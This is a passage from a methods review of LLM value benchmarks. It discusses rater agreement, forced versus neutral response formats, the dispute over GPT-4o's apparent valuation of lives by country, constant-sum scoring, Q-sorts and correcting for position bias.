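Agreement also depends on how finely the list divides values. In *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018), participants chose among eight values for arguments that a chatbot had collected. Average agreement was 63% to 68% across three groups of arguments, and 81% to 86% after the researchers combined related values. Part of this gain is an artefact, because combining labels can never lower percentage agreement and also raises chance agreement. But if a benchmark reports only two broad poles, some confusion between neighbouring values, such as security and conformity, is acceptable as long as both belong to the same pole.

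### Seeing a value and holding it

All of these checks concern perceived values, meaning those that readers see in a text. The ValueEval raters were instructed to answer "yes" if someone could use the value to justify the argument, even if they themselves disagreed. Han and colleagues object that such labels record the raters' ideas about values, including their stereotypes. They make the same objection to labels from language models, such as those in ValuePrism, a dataset of situations with the values at stake in them. They want to know whether an option appeals more to people who hold the value than to people who don't.

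An option can fail this test even if every rater agrees on its label. Suppose everyone sees that staying in her own flat gives the 70-year-old woman more freedom, but everyone also thinks that two falls in one winter are reason enough for her to move to the residence. People who care a lot about freedom then choose the residence as often as anybody else, so the item doesn't separate the two groups.

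Han and colleagues labeled the items in Value Portrait using the raters' own value scores. These labels can differ sharply from the ones a reader would choose, as two examples show. In the first, a user asks for alternatives to impulse spending when bored, and the answer suggests seeking thrills through urban exploration or geocaching. Most readers would surely label this stimulation, but its correlation with stimulation is 0.275, just under the threshold of 0.3. It is instead labeled as positive for hedonism (0.345) and negative for security (−0.335). In the second, the answer advises a student whose best friend takes drugs to involve an adult they trust. A reader might label this benevolence, but its correlation with benevolence is only 0.03, compared with 0.53 for conformity.

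The second example is much more convincing than the first. With about 46 raters, a measured correlation of 0.275 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.5, so the data can't show that the thrill-seeking answer is a poor measure of stimulation. For the advice about the friend, the plausible range for the correlation with conformity is roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Han and colleagues chose the number of raters to give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. By the usual formula, this takes about 85 raters, and 46 raters would detect a correlation of that size only about half the time. Many good items were probably dropped for this reason.

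Small samples also limit Han and colleagues' evidence against older datasets. Besides the few items that matched their labels, they found that 9 of 20 items from ValueNet and 11 of 20 from FULCRA correlated with at least one of the ten values. But with 40 raters per item and ten values, about 8 of 20 items would do so by chance. One ValueNet item, about buying someone gifts from Amazon Prime, is labelled universalism but correlates negatively with that value. Han and colleagues take this as a sign of inconsistent labelling, and it may be, but such a result could easily occur by chance.

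Even a strong correlation between a value and an answer doesn't show why people who hold the value like the answer. In the European survey data that Han and colleagues use elsewhere in their study, conformity, tradition and security all rise with age. An answer that older people prefer for some unrelated reason, perhaps its tone, would therefore tend to correlate with conformity. A language model has no age, so its agreement with that answer would be weak evidence that it favours conformity.

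The two checks therefore complement each other. If raters see freedom in an option and people who value freedom choose it more often, a designer has good grounds for the label. If only the correlation is present, something other than the option's content may explain it. To run the second check on a two-option item, a designer would ask people to choose between the options and compare their choices with their questionnaire scores. With 85 people per item and 35 items per person, a benchmark the size of GYROval would need about 540 participants, fewer than Value Portrait's 681.

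### Whose reading counts

Raters who share a background can agree on a reading that others would reject. About 90% of the MoralChoice raters were in the United States, and the rest were in other English-speaking countries. The ValueEval raters all had a Western background, although some of the arguments come from a Chinese website and from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic religious texts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues warn that such raters may misinterpret values implied in texts from other cultures.

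In the final labels, 10% of the 279 arguments from the *Nahj al-Balagha* are based on religious faith and none on respect for tradition. These shares seem low for a religious text but could be correct, since many of its sayings give practical moral advice and the researchers, some of whom work at Iranian universities, inspected all of these labels. Checking whether the first raters missed something would require a second group who know the text well.

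A single coefficient could hide such a difference or make it look like noise. Suppose five raters in one country see security in the supervised residence, while five in another see a son neglecting his duty to his mother. Agreement within each group is perfect, but when the groups are pooled, only 20 of the 45 pairs of raters agree, or 44%. Designers who want to compare models across cultures should therefore report agreement within each group as well as between groups.

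Low agreement can also occur within one culture, even among careful raters, because people read the same text differently. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the ValueEval data, an argument that a multi-party system would bring forward fresh ideas. One rater linked it to universalism, which makes sense if more parties give more people a say. Another linked it to achievement and personal security, perhaps because such a system might solve problems better.

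Some evidence suggests that carelessness isn't generally the main cause of disagreement. In *Taking a SEAT*, agreement was high on the topic of a text but relatively low on its values, whereas inattentive raters would presumably have disagreed about both. Homayounirad and colleagues also trained models to predict from an argument's wording whether raters would disagree about a value in it. Their best model reached an F1 score of 0.80 (a combined measure of how many of its predictions are correct and how many cases it finds), compared with 0.51 for random guessing. If raters had clicked at random, the wording would not have helped to predict their disagreement.

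This doesn't establish that the raters have stable differences in outlook. When Homayounirad and colleagues instead trained models to imitate individual raters and looked for differences between the predicted labels, the scores were only 0.25 to 0.36, worse than guessing. The models may have been too weak, or the labels too rare. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that some arguments are vague and people interpret them differently from one day to the next. Showing the raters the same options again after a few weeks would help test this, since a person with a stable interpretation should repeat it.

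When raters disagree about which value an option expresses, whatever the reason, a designer can't score it as a clear choice for one value. The designer can either drop the option or divide its score in proportion to the ratings. For example, if three of five raters see freedom in an option and two see tradition, choosing it adds 0.6 to the freedom score and 0.4 to the tradition score. Dropping is simpler, but dropping every contested option leaves mostly options that come close to naming their value.

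## Forcing a choice, allowing neutrality, or letting the model answer freely

Designers must also decide how the model may answer. The item about the 70-year-old woman who has fallen twice this winter works in several formats. In a forced choice, the model must choose between her own flat and the supervised residence. A designer can add a neutral option, such as "no preference" or "it depends". A designer can also turn the two options into statements in a long list that the model sorts by importance, or let the model advise the son in its own words.

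A free answer might well suggest that the woman wear an alarm around her neck, so that she can keep her flat and still get help after a fall. That may be good advice, but it avoids the conflict between freedom and security, so it doesn't show which the model prioritises. Designers force a choice to prevent this, but a forced answer looks the same whether the model strongly favours the option, slightly favours it, or would never have taken sides without the instruction.

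### The Political Compass, with and without force

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed how much forcing a choice mattered for the models of that time. The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Röttger and colleagues found twelve studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, and one team described this as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases".

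Röttger and colleagues gave the 62 statements to ten models, with the four options but no instruction to choose one. They counted an answer as valid if it picked exactly one option. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. Zephyr, a small open model, also gave none. The three Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements, and the two versions of Mistral 7B did so for 75.8% and 71.0%.

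Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, but 63 of the 100 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side only, and just 6 refused to answer. The 22 one-sided answers contained some kind of leaning, which a score based on valid answers misses.

Next, the researchers added one of four instructions to the prompt. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the most forceful warned that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers, whereas the GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6% and the older Mistral model 100%. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the ones that threatened bad consequences.

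These figures show how many valid answers each prompt produced, not which side the answers took. Even so, they suggest that comparing models' scores is risky, because one model's position may be based on all 62 statements and another's on only the few it answered. Which statements a model answers can also change with the wording of the threat.

Models from 2025 are far more willing to choose between two options, at least on everyday scenarios. In the English runs of GYROval, Didenko and colleagues collected 148,500 answers from twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 2,658 answers (1.79%) were neither A nor B. Of these, 51 were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable. In 38 cases, a model gave no usable answer to an item on any of its 30 runs, which accounts for 1,140 of the 2,658. All of these cases came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and three models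 by the Russian company Yandex.

Part of the difference from 2024 is probably due to the items. A statement about whether the rich pay too much tax invites a disclaimer more readily than a story about a family decision. A model that picks a side when forced to choose also may not favor either side when it can answer freely. GPT-4's forced answers to CDEval leaned clearly to one side on some dimensions, such as power distance, but in a spot check cited by Didenko and colleagues, five of its six free-text answers to CDEval items were balanced. Six answers are a very small sample, but they are consistent with how newer models respond when offered a neutral option.

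### The dispute over the value of lives

The best-known disagreement about forced choices concerns GPT-4o and human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that the model would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan. They arrived at this exchange rate in several steps:

1. The prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". An outcome could be a certain number of lives from one country.
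2. The researchers swapped the order of the outcomes, repeated the question and used the share of answers for each outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.
3. They fitted a utility to each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model appears to value it. The utility of outcome $x$ varies around a mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$.
4. For each country $X$, they fitted a curve that relates utility to the number of lives $N$.
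5. They read off how many lives from one country have the same utility as a given number from another.

The model for the third step, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, turns utilities into choice probabilities:

$$P = \Phi(d/s)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$, $d = \mu(x) - \mu(y)$ is the difference between the two means, $s$ is the square root of the two variances added together, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal means get a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the difference between the means grows. The curve in the fourth step is logarithmic:

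$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The logarithm makes the exchange rate very sensitive to the slope and constants of the curves. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope $a$, one Japanese life is worth $\exp\big((b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a\big)$ American lives. If the constants differ by 0.46, the rate is about 10 with a slope of 0.2 but only about 3 with a slope of 0.4. A rate of 10 can therefore mean that the model distinguishes sharply between the countries, or that it responds weakly to the number of lives, which would be a different but also serious flaw.

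Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal valuation was related to the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from country A with saving one person from country B. They tested every pair of the earlier study's 11 countries in both orders, three times each, which gave 330 answers per scale. One scale had five points, from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle, and the other omitted the middle point.

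On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time, so each of the 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 after rescaling. On the four-point scale, some countries again scored clearly higher than others. Each country appeared equally often as A and as B, so a bias toward one letter would have averaged out. These differences must therefore come from the country names or from chance.

Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to how researchers ask, and that it is risky to read them as deep-seated biases. Their experiment supports the warning, since anyone who saw only the five-point results would have reported perfect equality. But it does not refute the exchange rates, because average ratings cannot be converted into numbers of lives. Khan and colleagues note that they averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derived their rates from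 fitted utility curves.

A more important difference is that Khan and colleagues always put one life on each side, so choosing "no preference" never meant passing up the chance to save more lives. A model that values all lives equally would choose it, and so would a model that has learned never to rank nationalities. The exchange rates also depend on how the model responds to different numbers of lives. A model that valued lives equally and only broke ties in favour of Japan would still save ten Americans over one Japanese person, so its exchange rate would be close to 1. If the logarithmic curves fit as well as Mazeika and colleagues report, tie-breaking alone is very unlikely to produce a rate of 10.

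A better test would offer the neutral option with unequal numbers, such as ten American lives against one Japanese life. A model that values lives equally should pick the ten. If GPT-4o picked "no preference" there too, that would suggest it habitually avoids the subject rather than valuing lives equally.

Mazeika and colleagues argue for forcing a choice on similar grounds. They say that GPT-4o may deny preferring people from one country over another if asked directly, while its choices over many pairs reveal a ranking. A neutral option also lets a model deny a preference, and training it to give acceptable answers presumably makes it more likely to do so. The option can also hide a real but weak preference. A person who slightly prefers tea to coffee may tick "no preference" on a form and still usually order tea.

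In some uses, the system has to choose. A program that sends out the only free ambulance can't answer "no preference", and if it consistently breaks ties in favour of one group, that group benefits just as it would from a strong preference. Auditors should test such a program with forced choices, but for a chatbot that discusses immigration, they should be more interested in whether it takes sides when it doesn't have to.

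Mazeika and colleagues also point out that large models' choices are consistent with one another. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. So these models don't choose at random, but their consistent choices may not reflect values, since a program that always chose the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet would also have no cycles.

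### How often models choose neutrality

GPT-4o's behaviour on the five-point scale is less unusual than it may seem. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models take a neutral option when asked which of two conflicting values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should have priority. The model could choose either value, answer that the two "should be weighted equally", or answer that it depends or it cannot decide. Each model was asked 1,200 questions, covering every pair of 16 values in both orders and five wordings.

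The models gave one of the two neutral answers, which leave the values unranked, in 48.2% to 100% of cases. All of them would produce a full ranking under a forced choice.

"It depends" is a sensible answer to such an abstract question. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on whose secret it is and who is asking. The same answer would be more surprising from a model that knows the facts, so Mahajan and colleagues added the same two options to the 3,000 dilemmas of AIRiskDilemmas. The model families differed greatly. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly chose one of the two actions, while the Mistral 3 8B models gave a neutral answer in nearly every dilemma.

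This gap probably reflects more than a difference in values. The companies may have trained their models to be more or less cautious about taking sides. If so, a benchmark with a neutral option partly measures how readily a model takes sides, and a model could score low on every value only because it is cautious.

The two neutral answers also mean different things. "Equal" means that neither value outweighs the other, while "it depends" means that there is no general ranking, though a model that gives this answer may have firm preferences in every actual case. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "it depends", whereas Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" about 70% of the time. A benchmark with a single neutral option would make these two models look alike. Khan and colleagues' "no preference" is closer to "equal", and their results might have been different if the option had been "it depends on who the people are".

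Neutral answers are also awkward to score. Mahajan and colleagues left them out when they ranked the values, because keeping them would have created many ties. This can leave very little data. For a model that is neutral 95% of the time, only 60 of the 1,200 answers remain, while 16 values form 120 different pairs. At least half of the pairs would then have no decisive answer at all. The remaining answers are also a selection, since they come from the pairs and wordings on which the model was most willing to commit itself. (Leaving them out also changes how well stated values match revealed ones, which a later section covers.)

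Mahajan and colleagues describe a tension in which it is difficult to tell which of two good things matters more to a model unless they conflict, but forcing a choice between them makes the answers sensitive to framing. A designer can reduce this tension by running every item both with and without a neutral option. If the model takes the same side both times, it has a preference that it expresses without pressure. If it is neutral at first but leans the same way under repeated forcing, the preference is weak or hidden. If its forced answers switch between sides, it probably has no preference. Using both formats doubles the number of runs, but it gives much more information than forcing the same item 30 times.

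### Why forced choices have a constant sum

Forcing a choice also limits which comparisons the scores allow. Suppose a benchmark compares freedom, security and tradition in three items, one for each pair, and gives one point to the value chosen in each item. Every model's scores then add up to three. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they compare a respondent's values only with each other.

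Suppose we could see how strongly three models actually favour each value, from 0 to 10, and that each model, given two values, always picks the one it favours more.

| Model | Actual strength: freedom / security / tradition | Points: freedom / security / tradition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 8 / 7 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| B | 3 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| C | 5 / 6 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 0 |

Models A and B get identical scores, although A favours all three values far more strongly. B scores higher than C on freedom, although C favours freedom more. A gets no points for tradition, which it favours more strongly than B favours any of the three values.

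These points show that B puts freedom above security and that C does the opposite, but not that B values freedom more than C does. A headline such as "Model B is the most freedom-loving model" is therefore unsupported, unless it means only that freedom ranks higher among B's own values.

The same caution applies when comparing a model before and after training. If its security score rises, the score of at least one other value must fall, even if training didn't affect that value. A developer who saw the freedom score fall from 2 points to 1 might look for training data that weakened that value and find none.

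A constant sum also creates correlations. Suppose researchers test many models on $k$ values and all the scores vary equally, with variance $v$. Let $c$ be the average covariance between two of the scores. Because the total never changes, its variance is zero:

$$kv + k(k-1)c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The average correlation between values is therefore −1 when a benchmark measures two values, −0.5 when it measures three and −0.11 when it measures ten. If it measures only freedom and security, the scoring method forces models that score high on one to score low on the other. The effect is smaller with ten values, but it still matters for tests of Schwartz's theory, which predicts negative correlations between opposite values. Some negative correlations would appear even if the strengths of the values were unrelated.

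In GYROval, the constraint applies within each axis but not between axes. A model's secular and sacred shares always add up to 1, but its secular and emancipative shares can both be high. A correlation between the two axes therefore comes from the models or the items, not from the constraint.

Adding a neutral option removes the constant sum only if a neutral answer gives no points. The total then depends on how often the model chooses between the values, not on how strongly it holds them. If a neutral answer gives half a point to each value, the total is again always three. Utilities such as those of Mazeika and colleagues have a similar limitation, because adding the same number to all of a model's utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged. These utilities can show that GPT-4o favours one country over another, but not that it values Japan more than another model does.

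To compare the absolute strength of values, researchers need a format that lets a model rate every value highly, such as a rating scale. The main problem with rating scales is that models tend to agree with whatever they read.

### Sorting 140 statements

A Q-sort applies the logic of forced choice to a whole list at once. In this method, which psychologists developed to study people's viewpoints, respondents sort statements into columns that each have a fixed number of places. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, wrote 140 moral statements based mainly on Schwartz's 19 refined values and used nine columns:

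| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

A respondent can't rate everything as important, since only eight statements fit in the top column. Neutral ratings are allowed but limited to the 28 places in the middle. The scores always add up to zero, so the limits on comparing models described in the previous section apply here too. But one complete ranking settles the order of 9,730 pairs of statements, and a forced-choice test would have to be very long to cover them all pair by pair.

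Thirty-five people from 22 countries placed the statements in the columns on a screen. The models had a somewhat different task. They returned a list of all 140 statement numbers from most to least important, and a program cut the list into columns. Zheng and colleagues had twelve models do this ten times at each of two temperatures, which gave 240 sorts. (A higher temperature makes a model's output more random.)

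Some models produced almost the same sort each time. At temperature zero, the average correlation between two sorts by the same model was 0.997 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.473 for GPT-5.1. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B it was 1.000, even at the higher temperature of 0.7.

If a small model returns 140 statements in exactly the same order ten times with randomness switched on, it may have copied the order in which it received them. Checking that each number occurs exactly once would not catch this, but shuffling the statements before each run would.

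Zheng and colleagues also compared the models with the 35 human participants. They found three shared viewpoints among the participants, which they named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability, and used each statement's position in these viewpoints to map the statements in three dimensions. They made a similar map for each model and measured how well it matched the human map after rotation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 matched best at temperature zero, scoring about 0.37, while the very stable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.065. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that stability and alignment with people are separate properties.

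This comparison is weak evidence that the two can differ, though they surely can. The human map describes how different people disagree, while a model's map comes from the differences between ten runs of the same model, so it describes run-to-run variation more than the model's priorities. If a model reproduced one of the human viewpoints perfectly on all ten runs, there would be no variation to map and its match would be undefined. The match was undefined for both Qwen models, whose sorts never varied, and for Gemini 3 Flash Preview at temperature zero.

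In a simpler and more informative check, Zheng and colleagues averaged each model's sorts and correlated the result with the human viewpoint that fitted it best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest 0.33, so none of the models ordered the statements much as these people did. It is unclear how far this reflects the models' values, because ranking 140 statements at once is hard. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at 0.7, which is too inconsistent to expect a close match with any human viewpoint.

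People make a Q-sort manageable by first dividing the cards into rough piles. Models could also work in smaller steps, for example by choosing the most and least important of five statements at a time. They would still have to make trade-offs, but each answer would be much easier.

### Does free text change the answer?

Users mostly talk to models in free text, so it matters whether the leanings models show in forced choices also appear there. Röttger and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They used ten different prompts to ask for texts, such as a blog post, about each of the 62 Political Compass statements. GPT-4 then classified whether each text agreed with the statement, and was almost always right on 200 texts that two of the researchers had also labelled. The answers were in free text, but the prompts still told the models to take a clear stance.

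Switching from multiple-choice to free-text prompts reversed the majority answer on about a third of the statements, 19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. Every reversal was from agreement to disagreement. Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift to the economic right and towards libertarian positions, but the political direction of each change depended entirely on how the statement was worded. A tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree in free text, would explain the pattern without any change of political outlook.

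*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) also found an effect of format, using the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions. Models showed stronger cultural alignment when they were not forced to choose an answer. If this holds generally, forced-choice benchmarks underestimate how well models can reflect particular cultures.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* supports the same conclusion, but its results are harder to interpret. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, first chose between the two actions in each DailyDilemmas item. They then wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma and were told to begin with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more important. The value preferences from the choices correlated only weakly with those from the arguments,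 though the correlation was somewhat stronger in models with alignment training.

These two scores differ in more than answer length. One is based on which action the model chose, and the other on the order of its arguments, which may reflect habits of essay writing. The preferences from answers with five arguments also matched those from longer answers rather poorly. If the long answers don't give a stable ranking of values, no other measure could correlate strongly with them, even if the model's choices and essays expressed the same values.

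Didenko and colleagues cite an even lower figure from STONIC, a study of open models. The median correlation was 0.04 between a model's ranking of values in a questionnaire and its ranking of them when completing situations in free text.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), who concluded in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that large models, with at least 34 billion parameters, are relatively consistent between multiple-choice and free-form answers. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, counting paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. Models answered by choosing an option or by writing freely, and Llama 3 classified whether each written answer supported or opposed the topic. Moore and colleagues then measured the distance between answers on a scale where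 0 means identical and about 0.46 means a complete switch from support to opposition.

However, models tended to answer related questions on one topic somewhat less consistently in free text than in multiple choice. Consistency was 27% better in multiple choice for Yi, a Chinese model, but 20% worse for Llama 2. Moore and colleagues had no human comparison for the two formats, because people willing to write open answers were difficult to find.

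Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models' free answers are consistent with their forced choices. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option with the highest utility, as calculated from their forced choices. This is well above chance with several paintings to choose from, but choosing a favourite painting is a much less sensitive task than ranking nationalities.

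These studies probably disagree largely because they used different models and questions. Röttger and colleagues ran their free-text test on a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5, and the study of short and long answers used only small models. Moore and colleagues tested larger models and included many uncontroversial topics, on which models were clearly more consistent. Value benchmarks consist of questions on which sensible people disagree, so their designers should expect less consistency than Moore and colleagues found on average.

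The sizes of the effects also suggest that format affects fine measurements more than broad ones. When the format changes, a large model often still supports or opposes the same things, but the exact order of 16 or 301 values usually changes. Designers can test whether their scores apply to ordinary conversations by turning a sample of their items into user questions, without options or an instruction to take sides, and having people judge which pole, if any, each answer favours. For the woman of 70, they would also count how many answers suggest the alarm.

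## The order and labels of the options

In most two-option prompts, the first option is labelled A and the second B. A model that answers A may favour that option's content, or it may tend to pick A regardless of the content. Researchers call this second tendency position bias. It shows up on an exam because accuracy drops when the right answers move from A to another letter. A value benchmark has no right answers, so if the pro-freedom option is usually labelled A, a model biased towards A will appear to favour freedom.

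### A place or a letter

Position bias can come from a preference for a place, such as the top of the list, or from a preference for a letter. An ordinary prompt can't separate the two, since A always comes first. Researchers can isolate them by assigning the letters independently of the order. The item about the 70-year-old woman then has four layouts:

| First line | Second line | Choice of a model drawn to the letter A | Choice of a model drawn to the first place |
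|---|---|---|---|
| A. Own flat | B. Residence | Own flat | Own flat |
| A. Residence | B. Own flat | Residence | Residence |
| B. Own flat | A. Residence | Residence | Own flat |
| B. Residence | A. Own flat | Own flat | Residence |

The two models give the same answers in the first two layouts and opposite answers in the last two.

Researchers can also remove the letters and have the model write out the option it chooses. Any bias that remains must then come from the options' positions. With a long list, they can number the options in reverse order. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models still favoured options near the top of the list when these had the highest numbers, and the preference grew as the list got longer.

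Among older models, the letter usually mattered more. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on exam questions. Llama-30B answered 53.1% of the MMLU questions correctly in the original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 did best when the right answer was always C.

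Zheng and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation across the four letters was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, but only 1.0 when they removed them. Preferences for a position were less consistent across models. Some models had almost none, while Llama-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias even without letters.

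Removing the letters also changes the task, so the comparison does not fully isolate their effect. For the open models, the researchers computed the probability of each option's text and took the most probable option as the answer, rather than having the model name a letter. Most models became less accurate this way. Simple instructions didn't help much either. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order left the figure at 6.1, and asking it to think step by step only reduced it to 4.5.

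### Survey answers that approached chance

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found position bias in 43 models' answers to survey questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, they used 25 questions about matters such as sex, health insurance and income from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They presented the answer options in many different orders, kept the letter labels in alphabetical order, and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter. All the models had a substantial bias towards A, and the smaller ones often chose almost nothing else.

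In a further test on several families of untuned models, they varied the letters and positions of the options separately and found that letter bias was more common than position bias. They suspected that models favour A because English sentences often begin with it. When they replaced B with I, which begins sentences even more often, the small models switched to favouring I. Using letters with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, weakened the letter bias somewhat, but the models then showed more position bias, so choosing neutral letters is not enough by itself.

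When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders of the options, the untuned models gave every answer to a question almost the same probability. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more, but were still closer to a uniform distribution than to the American population's answers. GPT-4's answers came closest to the population's, but they were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

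It's hard to say why a language model's answers should match the census, since a model has no sex or health insurance. But the same pattern appeared in opinion surveys, including the Pew questions behind OpinionQA, which casts doubt on some conclusions about whom models represent. A model whose answers are close to uniform will seem to represent whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. Santurkar and colleagues had found that untuned models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Within the categories of income, politics and religion, these are the groups whose answers are closest to uniform.

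The uniform averages are ambiguous, though. If researchers place every answer under the letter A equally often, a model that always picks A will choose every answer equally often, even if it would favour one of them in a different format.

### Newer models lean in both directions

More recent models don't share a common bias towards A, and the direction of a model's bias can change from one prompt to another. Much of the evidence comes from studies in which models judge texts, which also involves choosing from a short list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), six models graded texts by choosing one of five described scores, listed in varying order. GPT-OSS-20B chose the score listed first too often, Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

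The layout of the prompt can reverse the direction of position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare pairs of summaries of 200 newspaper articles, showing each pair in both orders. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the article before the summaries, it picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of the pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, models favoured the summary next to the article. A benchmark designer who moves the scenario from above the options to below them could similarly reverse the bias without noticing.

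The answer format can also change which position a model favours. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated a verdict in open text, but towards the last-listed option by 12.9 points in a forced choice.

*CCD-Bench* (2025) is the main counterexample. It gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about cultural conflict, each with ten options that represented different regions of the world. The position of the options had a negligible effect on the choices. However, this result pools all 17 models. If some favoured early options and others late ones, these biases would largely cancel out, so a single model could still have a considerable bias.

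### Counterbalancing

Designers can correct for position bias by showing each item with its options in both orders and combining the answers, which is called counterbalancing. Suppose a model picks value 1 in 90% of runs when it is option A and in 50% of runs when it is option B:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{90 + 50}{2} = 70\%, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{90 - 50}{2} = 20 \text{ points}$$

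The model chooses value 1 in 70% of runs overall, and the position of value 1 moves the result by 20 points in either direction. Because A is also the first option, these 20 points include the effects of both the letter and the position. Swapping the options and averaging the results cancels both effects, so a designer doesn't need to know which one causes the shift.

A benchmark that used only one order would report 90% or 50%, depending on whether value 1 was option A or B. The error also differs between models. If a second model also favours value 1 in 70% of runs but has a 20-point bias towards B, a benchmark that always makes value 1 option A would give the two models 90% and 50%. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed order, like the one in GYROval's main run, adds a separate offset to each model's score.

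The simple average assumes that position shifts the percentage by the same number of points in both orders. This is doubtful near 0% or 100%, where there is little room left to move. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting models that act as judges, therefore estimates the two effects on a logistic scale. For a two-option value item, this becomes

$$P(\text{value 1 as A}) = \sigma(s + b), \qquad P(\text{value 1 as B}) = \sigma(s - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

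where $s$ is the strength of the preference for value 1 and $b$ is the pull of option A. In the example, $s + b = \ln 9$ and $s - b = 0$, so both $s$ and $b$ equal $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Without the pull of A, the model would choose value 1 with probability $\sigma(1.10) = 0.75$. The corrected estimate is thus 75% instead of 70%. A gap of this size rarely matters for one item, but it could matter when comparing models with very different position effects.

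### When a locked model looks neutral

A model that always answers B picks value 1 whenever it is option B and never when it is option A, so it picks value 1 50% of the time on average across the two orders.

| Behaviour | Value 1 as A | Value 1 as B | Average | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours value 1 and is drawn to A | 90% | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
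| Always answers B | 0% | 100% | 50% | −50 |

The model that always answers B has a position lock, meaning it returns the same letter in both orders. Its average matches that of a model that chooses at random or one that weighs the values equally. Counterbalancing keeps the bias from favouring either value, but anyone who sees only the average will mistake the model for a neutral one.

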